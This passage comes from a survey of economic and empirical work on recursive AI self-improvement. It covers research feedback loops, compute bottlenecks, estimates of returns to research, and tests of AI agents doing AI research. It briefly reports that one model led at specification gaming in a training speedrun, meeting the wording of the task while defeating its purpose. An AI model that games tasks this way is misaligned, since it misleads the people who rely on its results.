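A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in Christiano's doublings, infinitely many fit into a limited time. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no such date. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires the times of all the rounds to have a finite total and the improvements to add up to more than any limit. Adding 1 to A each round is enough if the times shrink fast enough, but even multiplying A by an enormous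 and growing factor isn't enough if the times shrink too slowly. Li and colleagues reach a matching result in a model with a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect, where AI can grow faster than any exponential but can't become infinite in a finite time.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. A new way of making chips takes decades, and a better way of training a model takes months. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but such changes are a tiny part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. It would accelerate as AI took over and generations shortened, become exponential again at a much higher pace once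 generations couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off.

The top speed of self-improvement then depends on how short a round can be. If each round takes at least three months and doubles AI's efficiency, AI can become at most 16 times as efficient each year. Part of the gap between narrow superhuman skill and recursive self-improvement may therefore be waiting time rather than missing ability. An AI that is superhuman at writing training code still has to wait for the training run to finish.

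Ruling out infinity does little to rule out a fast takeoff, and Ord warns against reading his result that way. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. His argument applies to the last stretch of the curve, where progress speeds up until the model breaks down, and the world would have changed a great deal before then.

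He also doubts that measurements can settle which kind of growth is under way. If A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten points a month, A would never become infinite, though the early figures would look like the start of growth that does. Whether a process becomes infinite depends on how it grows at every later level, and a few years of data can't show that.

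### Many weak researchers and one strong one

The standard model counts AI researchers by their total output, which implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and separates two ways in which AI can improve. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much output a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

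The model treats research as a collection of tasks that all need doing, so plenty of one makes up only partly for a lack of another. A number σ between 0 and 1 measures how well it does so, with 0 meaning not at all. If efficiency were unlimited, AI would finish its own tasks instantly and the human researchers could concentrate on the rest. Total research would then be larger than what the humans could do alone by a factor of:

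(1 / share of tasks only humans can do)^(1 / (1 − σ))

The table shows this ceiling for two values of σ, the lowest possible one and the one Tadepalli uses as a baseline.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

An AI that is superhuman at half of research tasks can speed up research as a whole by a factor of two to six, no matter how cheap and fast it is. Most of the potential gain comes from automating the last few percent of tasks. In these models, this is the clearest reason that narrow superhuman skill can be far from an intelligence explosion.

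Too little compute is just as limiting as too few skills. If AI can do nearly every task but a company's compute supplies only as much work as its 1,000 human researchers do, the total can't exceed the work of 2,000 people. If AI learns to do more tasks, the same compute is only spread across more of them. Efficiency has to keep rising to increase the number of AI workers, much as population growth increased the number of human researchers in Jones's model.

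An explosion therefore needs two returns above 1. Each time cumulative research doubles, both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling set by the human-only tasks must more than double. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the work, but an explosion can still occur if that share shrinks fast enough.

This makes the step from narrow skill to full automation look less like a sharp threshold at 100%. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, reports that economists disagree on this point. In several models, the tasks that are hardest to improve keep growth bounded, but in a recent model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can explode despite these bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

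Tadepalli estimates how fast the human-only share is shrinking by using the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Tadepalli estimates from the distribution of METR's task lengths that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do half of all AI research, four doublings would reduce that share to about 1%. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate four doublings would take a little under a year and a half.

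That calculation assumes that a system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, which fits today's AI poorly. The systems that proved famous theorems can't edit Patel's videos, a task that doesn't take a human editor long. If the hardest remaining tasks are hard for reasons other than length, a longer horizon won't lead to their automation at the same rate. More than half of the growth in the horizon also came from growth in compute, which a software-only loop wouldn't have.

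After removing the part due to compute, Tadepalli's baseline estimates are 3.45 for the return on capability (plausible range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the return on efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are above 1, but both ranges extend below it. An explosion followed in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli doesn't treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the input data are too weak, come from different periods and describe how AI developed in the past.

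The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. Efficiency was the weaker return in 80% of them, and knowing only how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. On these estimates, AI is learning new research tasks fast enough, but its efficiency may not be improving fast enough for it to do them in the quantities required. This goes against the common intuition that the obstacle is what AI can't yet do.

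Tadepalli's model only partly solves the problem of the students and Alec Radford. Within a single task, it still treats better work as equivalent to more work. Choosing which research directions to pursue is one such task, so in the model a cheap AI with mediocre judgement can match an expensive one with excellent judgement. The model treats an AI with far better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient. Some forecasters expect such superhuman judgement to drive an intelligence explosion, and the model leaves that route out.

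### Spurts

AI could also speed up only some parts of the technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If both processes used the same amount of compute at first, training would become only twice as efficient even if AI reduced the compute for the one it can improve to zero. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process.

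They call this a growth spurt and consider spurts very likely. A spurt can also end because a part is close to perfect. Code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double its performance. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where a fair test is expensive. A company in the middle of a spurt would see its research accelerating but couldn't easily tell whether the acceleration would last.

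Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. Only the former have to feed back for the loop to run. AI could therefore keep getting better at making AI efficient while its usefulness elsewhere rises slowly, for example because data about other kinds of work are scarce. Recursive self-improvement would then be under way with little effect on world output. They accept that the line is blurred in reality, since mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check and would benefit too. Their model formalizes the disagreement between Patel and Wu over whether skill at measurable targets spreads to everything else. None of the models predicts how much it spreads, so that has to be measured.

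### A threshold without a level of intelligence

People often imagine that the loop will take off when AI reaches some level, such as that of a good human researcher. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that the threshold doesn't belong to any particular level. He describes the loop by a reproduction number, much like the *k* of Fermi's pile:

R = (gain × share that gets through) / hardening

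The gain is how much a step forward in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. The share that gets through is the fraction of this gain that reaches the next system after checking, training and deployment. Hardening is how much harder each step makes the next one. If the whole gain gets through, R in the standard model equals a/b, which is r. If half the gain is lost, perhaps because people can't review AI's results quickly enough, R is half of r.

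As with *k*, the threshold is 1. A weak system can exceed it if its results are quickly used to build its successor, while a highly capable system can fall below it if its results go unread. Getting from narrow skill to a self-sustaining loop might therefore depend less on making AI smarter than on rebuilding the research process around it.

A field's speed of progress is a poor guide to whether its R is above or below 1. Extra money and staff speed up each round of the loop, but in Burtsev's basic model they increase the gains and the hardening by the same proportion, so R stays the same. AI can therefore improve very quickly with R below 1. When R is just above 1, the amplification is slow enough to pass for normal progress, as in Chicago. The length of a round also limits the speed, as in Ord's analysis. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to produce better research, its effects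 can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers there are.

Burtsev illustrates this with five runs of the model that begin in 2026 and differ only in the gain. In these runs, existing methods of AI research can take AI only up to a limit, and progress slows as AI approaches it. He places AGI halfway to the limit and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. The starting value of R follows from his assumption that half of the gain gets through at present.

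| Run | Gain | R at the start | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly self-amplifying | 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These runs are illustrations, not forecasts. He set the first row to match expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, and nobody has measured the gain. The 72 years in that row come from the assumed limit, because without feedback, progress slows to 4% of its starting speed near superintelligence. In the two fastest runs, R is well above 1 from the first day, so the loop is already amplifying itself at the start.

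The pattern across the rows is more useful than the dates. Feedback shortens the wait from AGI to superintelligence far more than the wait for AGI, because its effects have had longer to build up. Between the first row and the last, the wait for AGI shrinks by a factor of about 5 and the later wait by a factor of 160. Two people who disagree by only a few years about when AGI will arrive may therefore disagree by decades about how long superintelligence will take to follow. Even in the second row, where R never reaches the threshold of 1, feedback makes superintelligence arrive about 22 years sooner.

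In the third row, R rises slightly above 1 for a while, then falls back below it well before AGI because research has become harder. Burtsev expects this pattern from any single approach to AI, and thinks a new approach could raise the limit and start another episode. This view fits a history with several bursts of progress better than one with a single explosion.

He then extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 alone and each gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined R is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 that neither reaches alone. In his example of an open research community, no laboratory is above 1 by itself, but the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three secretive laboratories. Runaway self-improvement in this model therefore does not require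 the single project in Yudkowsky's picture of foom. Hanson thought that leaks and shared ideas would keep any one project from running away, but here they can cause the whole field to run away.

### What the equations leave out

None of these models can include increases in intelligence, the part that interested Good most, because nobody has a formula for how much more a smarter researcher discovers. In the standard model, A stands for efficiency, and Ord calls the result a labour explosion because AI produces ever more workers of the same quality. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since AI could also use its research time to make itself smarter whenever that would speed up research more. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that capability gains might be worth more than any number of extra researchers.

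Measuring intelligence instead of efficiency brings back the problem with Bostrom's formula, which is that intelligence has no agreed unit. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, but the rating scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A measure can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. As an AI's accuracy on some set of tasks approaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes grows without limit, but even at 100% it may be unable to do other tasks.

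Most of the models also hold compute fixed and count only the compute needed to run the AI researchers. Real research also needs compute for experiments, which Tadepalli names as possibly one of the biggest obstacles missing from his model. Most of the models leave out training data. The equations also don't include human decisions that might slow the loop, such as a company waiting for safety tests between rounds of improvement or a government limiting those rounds.

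These models also don't derive the effort needed to automate the remaining research tasks. The standard equation starts after that work is finished, while Tadepalli extends a past trend and Burtsev chooses a curve. The same mathematics can therefore produce a delay of decades if the modeller assumes that the last few tasks need a new kind of AI, or a year or two if the modeller assumes that longer time horizons will be enough.

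Economists developed these equations for industries that grow by a few percent a year, and AI researchers now apply them to growth many times faster. Chan and colleagues warn that the equations may not hold at those rates, partly because some problems have to be solved one after another. In Jones's equation, a large enough number of researchers can do in a moment what ten do in years, if *a* is above zero, but in practice one experiment often depends on the result of another.

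## Estimates of how strong the loop is

A self-improvement loop explodes if r, the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, is above 1, and fades if r is below 1. AI has not yet done all of AI research, so estimates of r start from what human researchers have achieved. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use that record to ask what would happen if AI did all the research while the number of chips stayed the same.

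### Gains and researchers

Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Since late 2021, the price of running a model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months. The training figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, while the price also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubles roughly every six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. It therefore halved about every nine months, close to the eight-month rate for training.

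Research effort is harder to count. For image recognition, Epoch AI used the number of people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Training efficiency doubled about every nine months, and cumulative research about every twelve or thirteen. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. This gives an r of about 4, but they advise treating that estimate with particular caution.

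They then raise the estimate for two reasons. Techniques that developers apply after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. Systems also gain new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture, which might double r again. Their best guess for r is between about 1 and 4. The first adjustment holds only if the number of people working on post-training techniques grew no faster than the rest of the field. That is doubtful for language models, where such work started from almost nothing a few years ago.

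The table shows what different values of r would mean if the first doubling after AI takes over lasts a month, as Eth and Davidson assume for illustration. It ignores duplicated effort.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to 32 times the start | Time to 1,000 times the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 4.4 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 7 months | 2 years |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 3.5 months | 5 months |
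| 2.4 | 33% shorter | 2.6 months | 3 months |

Even with an r of 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year and more slowly after that. Eth and Davidson consider the first year's gain roughly comparable to today's pace once they include hardware growth.

Whatever r is now, it has to fall eventually, because software on a fixed set of chips can only get so good. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should be just above human level. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest AI systems at the time took nearly 10^26 operations to train, so training could become about a hundred times as efficient before it matched the brain. This comparison is only a loose guide to how much room for improvement is left, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already designed.

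### Do better algorithms need more chips?

All of these figures come from years when researchers' access to compute was growing. The compute used to train notable AI systems grew about fourfold a year after 2010. More compute allows more or larger experiments, so some of the progress that Eth and Davidson credit to researchers may have come from the added compute. A software-only loop would add AI researchers without adding compute.

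Research effort and compute grew together, so the historical record can't separate their effects. Crediting all of the gains in image recognition to researchers gives an r of 1.4, while crediting half of them to compute gives 0.7. From the same data, the first estimate implies that a thousandfold improvement would take five months, and the second implies more than four years.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, any researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on methods that need little compute, such as prompting. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that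 small experiments may become less informative as AI improves. If the best model were the size of a GPT-12, researchers might learn little about it from testing a model the size of GPT-3.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on research compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily an AI company can replace one with the other. If they are good substitutes, adding many AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips; otherwise, most of the new researchers will be waiting for compute.

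Two models fitted to the same data give opposite answers on whether researchers can replace compute. They can in the model that treats all research compute alike, but not in the one that allows for the growing size of the leading models. The choice of model matters because a company's research compute could grow tenfold while its best model also comes to need ten times as much compute to train. The company would then have ten times as much compute for experiments but could run no more full-size experiments than before.

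The disagreement is therefore about whether a trick that works on a small model also works on a large one. If it usually does, a fixed supply of chips is a mild constraint. If researchers have to test ideas at nearly full size, adding AI researchers hardly changes the number of useful experiments a year, and progress can speed up only if they choose better experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for new tests to settle this. One such test would be to give similar teams the same problem and different amounts of compute, then see how much the extra compute helps.

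The time it takes to train each new model is another obstacle. Eth and Davidson think developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Suppose a training run takes three months and training becomes 16 times as efficient. Developers could put the whole gain into a better model and still wait three months, or they could split it and train a model with the equivalent of four times the compute in about three weeks. The rounds get shorter, but each brings a smaller improvement. Eth and Davidson conclude that both obstacles would slow the loop but might not stop it from accelerating. They don't subtract a fixed amount from r for either, so the range of 1 to 4 doesn't include a penalty for scarce compute.

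### Naam's shortfall

In his September 2026 essay, Naam accepts that narrow superintelligence is already here and expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. But he argues that real research is much harder than the benchmarks suggest and that large gains in test scores bring much smaller gains in what AI can do. He also saw no sign that progress was speeding up. Less than six weeks later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had been speeding up, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

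Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so the field may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. For example, if each year's improvement takes 40% more research than the last, and AI makes researchers 40% more productive every year, progress continues at the same pace. A company could then truthfully report large benefits from AI even though its progress had not accelerated.

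His main estimate is that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The accompanying chart links to a model by Cunningham and colleagues, who find a much smaller shortfall when they calibrate it. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating without extra people or compute, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop would therefore have to be about 1.7 times as strong.

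A shortfall of five to ten times on the same scale would mean a point adds only 1.5% to 3%. With a model that scores ten points higher, researchers would get about 2.4 times as much done if each point adds 9%, but only 16% to 34% more done if each adds 1.5% to 3%. Naam puts weight on data from OpenAI, which he considers evidence of a weak loop, while Cunningham and colleagues rely on what engineers say about their own productivity. Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, in which case the true shortfall would be larger than 1.7 times.

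The size of the shortfall also depends on what is measured. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop combines the effect of past discoveries on new ones with the effect of better AI on research. These two effects must add up to more than 1. If they contribute 0.6 and 0.1, the whole loop needs to be more than 1.4 times as strong, but AI's part needs to be more than four times as strong if the other part stays the same. The apparent shape of AI progress similarly depends on the measure of ability. If an index rises by the same number of points every year and each rise doubles the length of the tasks AI can do, a chart of the index shows a straight line, while a chart of task length shows exponential growth for the same models.

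None of these multiples is precise. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists who built the model call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper finds that the benefit per point has been rising recently. Naam says he could be wrong too, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that huge numbers of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains or make up for the weakness of the loop. Eth and Davidson expect AI to do the work of millions of top researchers by the time it can automate the whole field. They allow that the number might start much lower. If an AI needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. In the growth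 equation, the gain from adding researchers depends on how much they duplicate one another's work. A million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast if the exponent for duplicated effort is 0.5, but only 16 times as fast if it is 0.2.

### A successor 70% as intelligent

An older argument by Naam uses no data about AI. He supposed that making a mind twice as intelligent might be four times as hard, because the difficulty of many real problems grows much faster than their size. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This figure assumes that difficulty rises with the square of intelligence and that a designer at level 1 can build only its own equal. A designer at level 2 could then build something at level √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.

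But the example starts with a team at level 1 that has already built an AI at level 2. If that AI works under the same rule for the same length of time, it can build a successor at level 2.83. The next two successors reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the sequence levels off at 4. A reader of Naam's put the idea into a spreadsheet with this starting point, and improvement levelled off there too.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, quotes the argument and raises several objections. An AI could always copy itself, so it would never have to accept a less intelligent successor. The levelling off also assumes that every round uses the same amount of computing. With ten times as much, the ceiling in the example rises from 4 to 40. And Good and later writers needed intelligence only to level off well above human level, not to rise forever. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if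 there's an intelligence explosion?*, has similarly come to doubt that debates about AI safety should centre on whether an explosion happens.

The ceiling disappears if each designer adds to earlier work instead of starting over. For example, if intelligence grows with the square root of cumulative research, r is 0.5. Intelligence then rises by the same amount each year without limit, although its percentage growth rate falls.

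Gwern also disputes the claim that a better mind would gain little on hard problems. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is hard, yet by 2007 researchers had a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Small advantages can also have large effects. Based on their ratings, the best chess program of 2016 would be expected to score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and to win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

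These replies are effective against an argument that a takeoff is mathematically impossible, but they are mostly irrelevant to Naam's newer argument, which relies on measurements of how much AI currently speeds up research.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that diminishing returns have appeared in almost every field and that AI research will be no exception. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research in today's money led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Automating research doesn't restore the easy discoveries that have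 already been made.

One of his examples shows why this doesn't settle the question. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. To keep up the pace, the industry needed about 18 times as much research, or a little over four doublings. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling of research came with about five doublings of transistors. Eth and Davidson likewise estimate an r of about 5 for recent AI chips and 7 for computer hardware over a longer period, though they think both may be too high. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, yet r stayed far above 1. There was no explosion because people did the research, and their numbers didn't double whenever the chips improved.

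Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains. He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially.

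METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has recently grown about sevenfold a year, faster than the fourfold growth in training compute. This weakens the claim that gains are always linear. It doesn't show that intelligence in general is growing this fast, because better software explains part of the difference and the measure covers a limited range of tasks.

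Thorstad also disputes a stronger claim than many versions of a fast takeoff make. He argues against the claim that growth will be sustained until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he puts the burden of proof on those who predict it. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond what people know. An AI that became ten times as good at research and then stalled would be consistent with his argument and could still transform the world within a few years.

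### Losses in every round

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI has become central to AI research and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but he doubts that the gains will feed back at full strength. For recursive self-improvement to run away, he writes, models must keep building better models, each generation must improve by more than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects friction to keep all three conditions from being met, and therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

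He thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents can already run experiments by themselves to reduce a model's error at predicting text it hasn't seen, but a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. In the later stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which takes a different skill from improving a single number.

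Lambert doesn't estimate the size of the losses, but Burtsev's formula shows how much they could matter. If r is 1.2, losing a fifth of each gain reduces the strength of the loop to 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. If r is 3, more than two-thirds of each gain has to be lost before the loop falls below the threshold. Modest losses would therefore be enough to bear out Lambert's objection at the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range, but near the top most of the gains would have to disappear.

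Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. He also points to a study of patents, which found that their number per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are a weak basis for a forecast because they give a trivial invention the same weight as the transistor.

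### Patel's answers

In November 2026, Patel replied to readers who doubted his prediction of superintelligence by 2030. Some of their objections resemble Naam's and Lambert's. One reader who uses AI at work every day saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He estimated that information technology is about 1% of the economy and said clearly defined coding tasks are only a small part of that. But he doesn't think AI has to be good at ordinary jobs before it can speed up AI research, where results are easier to check.

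Patel answered Cindy Wu's objection about defining the targets by proposing several measures that don't depend on any particular training method. Developers could test how fast an AI learns a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could also train an AI only on text from before 1700 and see how quickly it works out general relativity.

These tests would be harder to game than a single benchmark, but some would be slow. The relativity test, for example, needs a newly trained model for every new training method. If AI could judge its improvements properly only with tests like this, getting reliable feedback would make each round of the loop take longer.

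Wu also argued that defining good measures takes the right data. Patel's answer relies on an experiment he funded with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, using compute that cost between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. Researchers can do both without expertise in any other field, so Patel expects AI will be able to as well.

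If he is right, a shortage of outside experts won't hold back this part of AI research. But the experiment used public data and covered only the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. The worst losses Lambert describes come later, when developers try to make a model more useful without damaging what it already does well. Patel also cites reasoning models, which researchers first developed on school mathematics and simple programming and later found useful in many other fields. These models are better evidence against Lambert because they involve later training and skills that spread beyond the original tasks.

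### The assumption behind each estimate

Each of these conclusions turns on an assumption that the others don't all share.

| Source | Conclusion | Assumption on which it turns |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | r is probably between 1 and 4 | Past gains came mainly from researchers, not from growing compute |
| Whitfill and Wu | Researchers can replace compute in one model but not in the other | Small experiments either do or don't show what works at full size |
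| Cunningham and colleagues | The loop is about 1.7 times too weak | Engineers report accurately how much AI helps them |
| Naam | The loop is five to ten times too weak | Better AI will keep adding as little to research as he thinks it does now |
| Thorstad | Sustained explosive growth is unlikely | Ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers |
| Lambert | Progress will look more linear than exponential | Skill at narrow, measurable research tasks carries over poorly to the rest |
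| Patel | Superintelligence will arrive by 2030 | Skill at those same tasks carries over well |

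## Controlled tests of AI doing AI research

Lambert and Patel disagree about whether an AI that is very good at narrow, measurable research tasks will also be good at the rest of AI research. Many researchers have assumed that it will. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 17 described a path on which AI first gets good at programming and then gradually becomes an independent researcher. One scientist at a leading AI company said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Several groups have since tested this assumption by giving AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, a research problem and the computing power to work on it.

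### Problems with a checkable answer

In parts of mathematics, AI is now ahead of the best people. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, too, the two differ only in their plus and minus signs, but the permanent seems far harder to compute. With standard methods, the determinant of a 20-by-20 table takes about 2,700 multiplications and the permanent about 21 million. For a 40-by-40 table, the figures are about 21,000 and 44 trillion. The proofs show that the number of additions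 and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's width.

Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October. A fast method from the 1990s can split any network into two groups so that the number of links between them is guaranteed to be at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, so almost no computer scientist would expect a fast method to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, so AI can evidently be original when somebody has already stated the problem.

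Mathematicians had stated both problems long before, so the AI didn't have to decide what was worth proving. Both proofs also have versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. An AI can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard the failures, without anyone having to trust its judgment of its own work. Chan and colleagues write that recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on similarly fast, checkable feedback in training, because models can learn from which of their own attempts succeed. They think AI could become superhuman in such fields long before it does so generally.

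### AI research with a score to climb

Some AI research can be scored automatically. In April 2026 Anthropic presented an automated researcher for the "weak-to-strong" problem, which is how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. People may face this problem if they have to supervise AI that is cleverer than they are. Suppose the strong model would score 60% by copying the weak one and 80% if it learned from perfect answers. A method that gets it to 75% has closed three-quarters of the gap, and an agent can calculate this fraction after every experiment. Anthropic's agents worked on the problem in parallel, and a program scored them by how well the strong model performed. The agents beat the human researchers they were compared with. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison as bounded.

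Public contests to train small models quickly are another convenient test. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a training recipe for a small language model that took 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps, which the agents could not look up because they had no internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques in the winning runs all resembled published ones.

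In a similar contest, models try to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip as fast as possible. Fable 5 got the best result, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly shallow changes. According to the title of the write-up, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 also led at specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose.

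Human contributions to these contests have sometimes gone deeper. One listed in *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training. It cut the language-model record by 21% in October 2024, and Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, later used a version of it to train its large Kimi models. A narrow contest therefore produced a widely useful tool, as Patel would expect, although its inventors were people rather than AI systems.

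The same essay describes an AI method that made part of the protein-folding program AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task called the AI's strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Executing known strategies better is still valuable, but the gains will run out sooner without new ideas.

Even agents that rewrite themselves work toward a target that people have chosen. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the experiments Kirgis and colleagues list, coding agents modify their own code, and their scores on two programming tests determine which versions are kept. Parts of the search procedure never change. This is literally recursive self-improvement, but someone first had to define "better", which Wu considers most of the work.

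### Rediscovering a hidden method

Epoch AI has tested whether agents can find a research idea as well as carry it out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. From a recent paper that the models had never seen, the researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on AI chips, cut off their internet access, and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. They then measured how much of SDPO's gain each model had achieved.

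By a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and with the same training time the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

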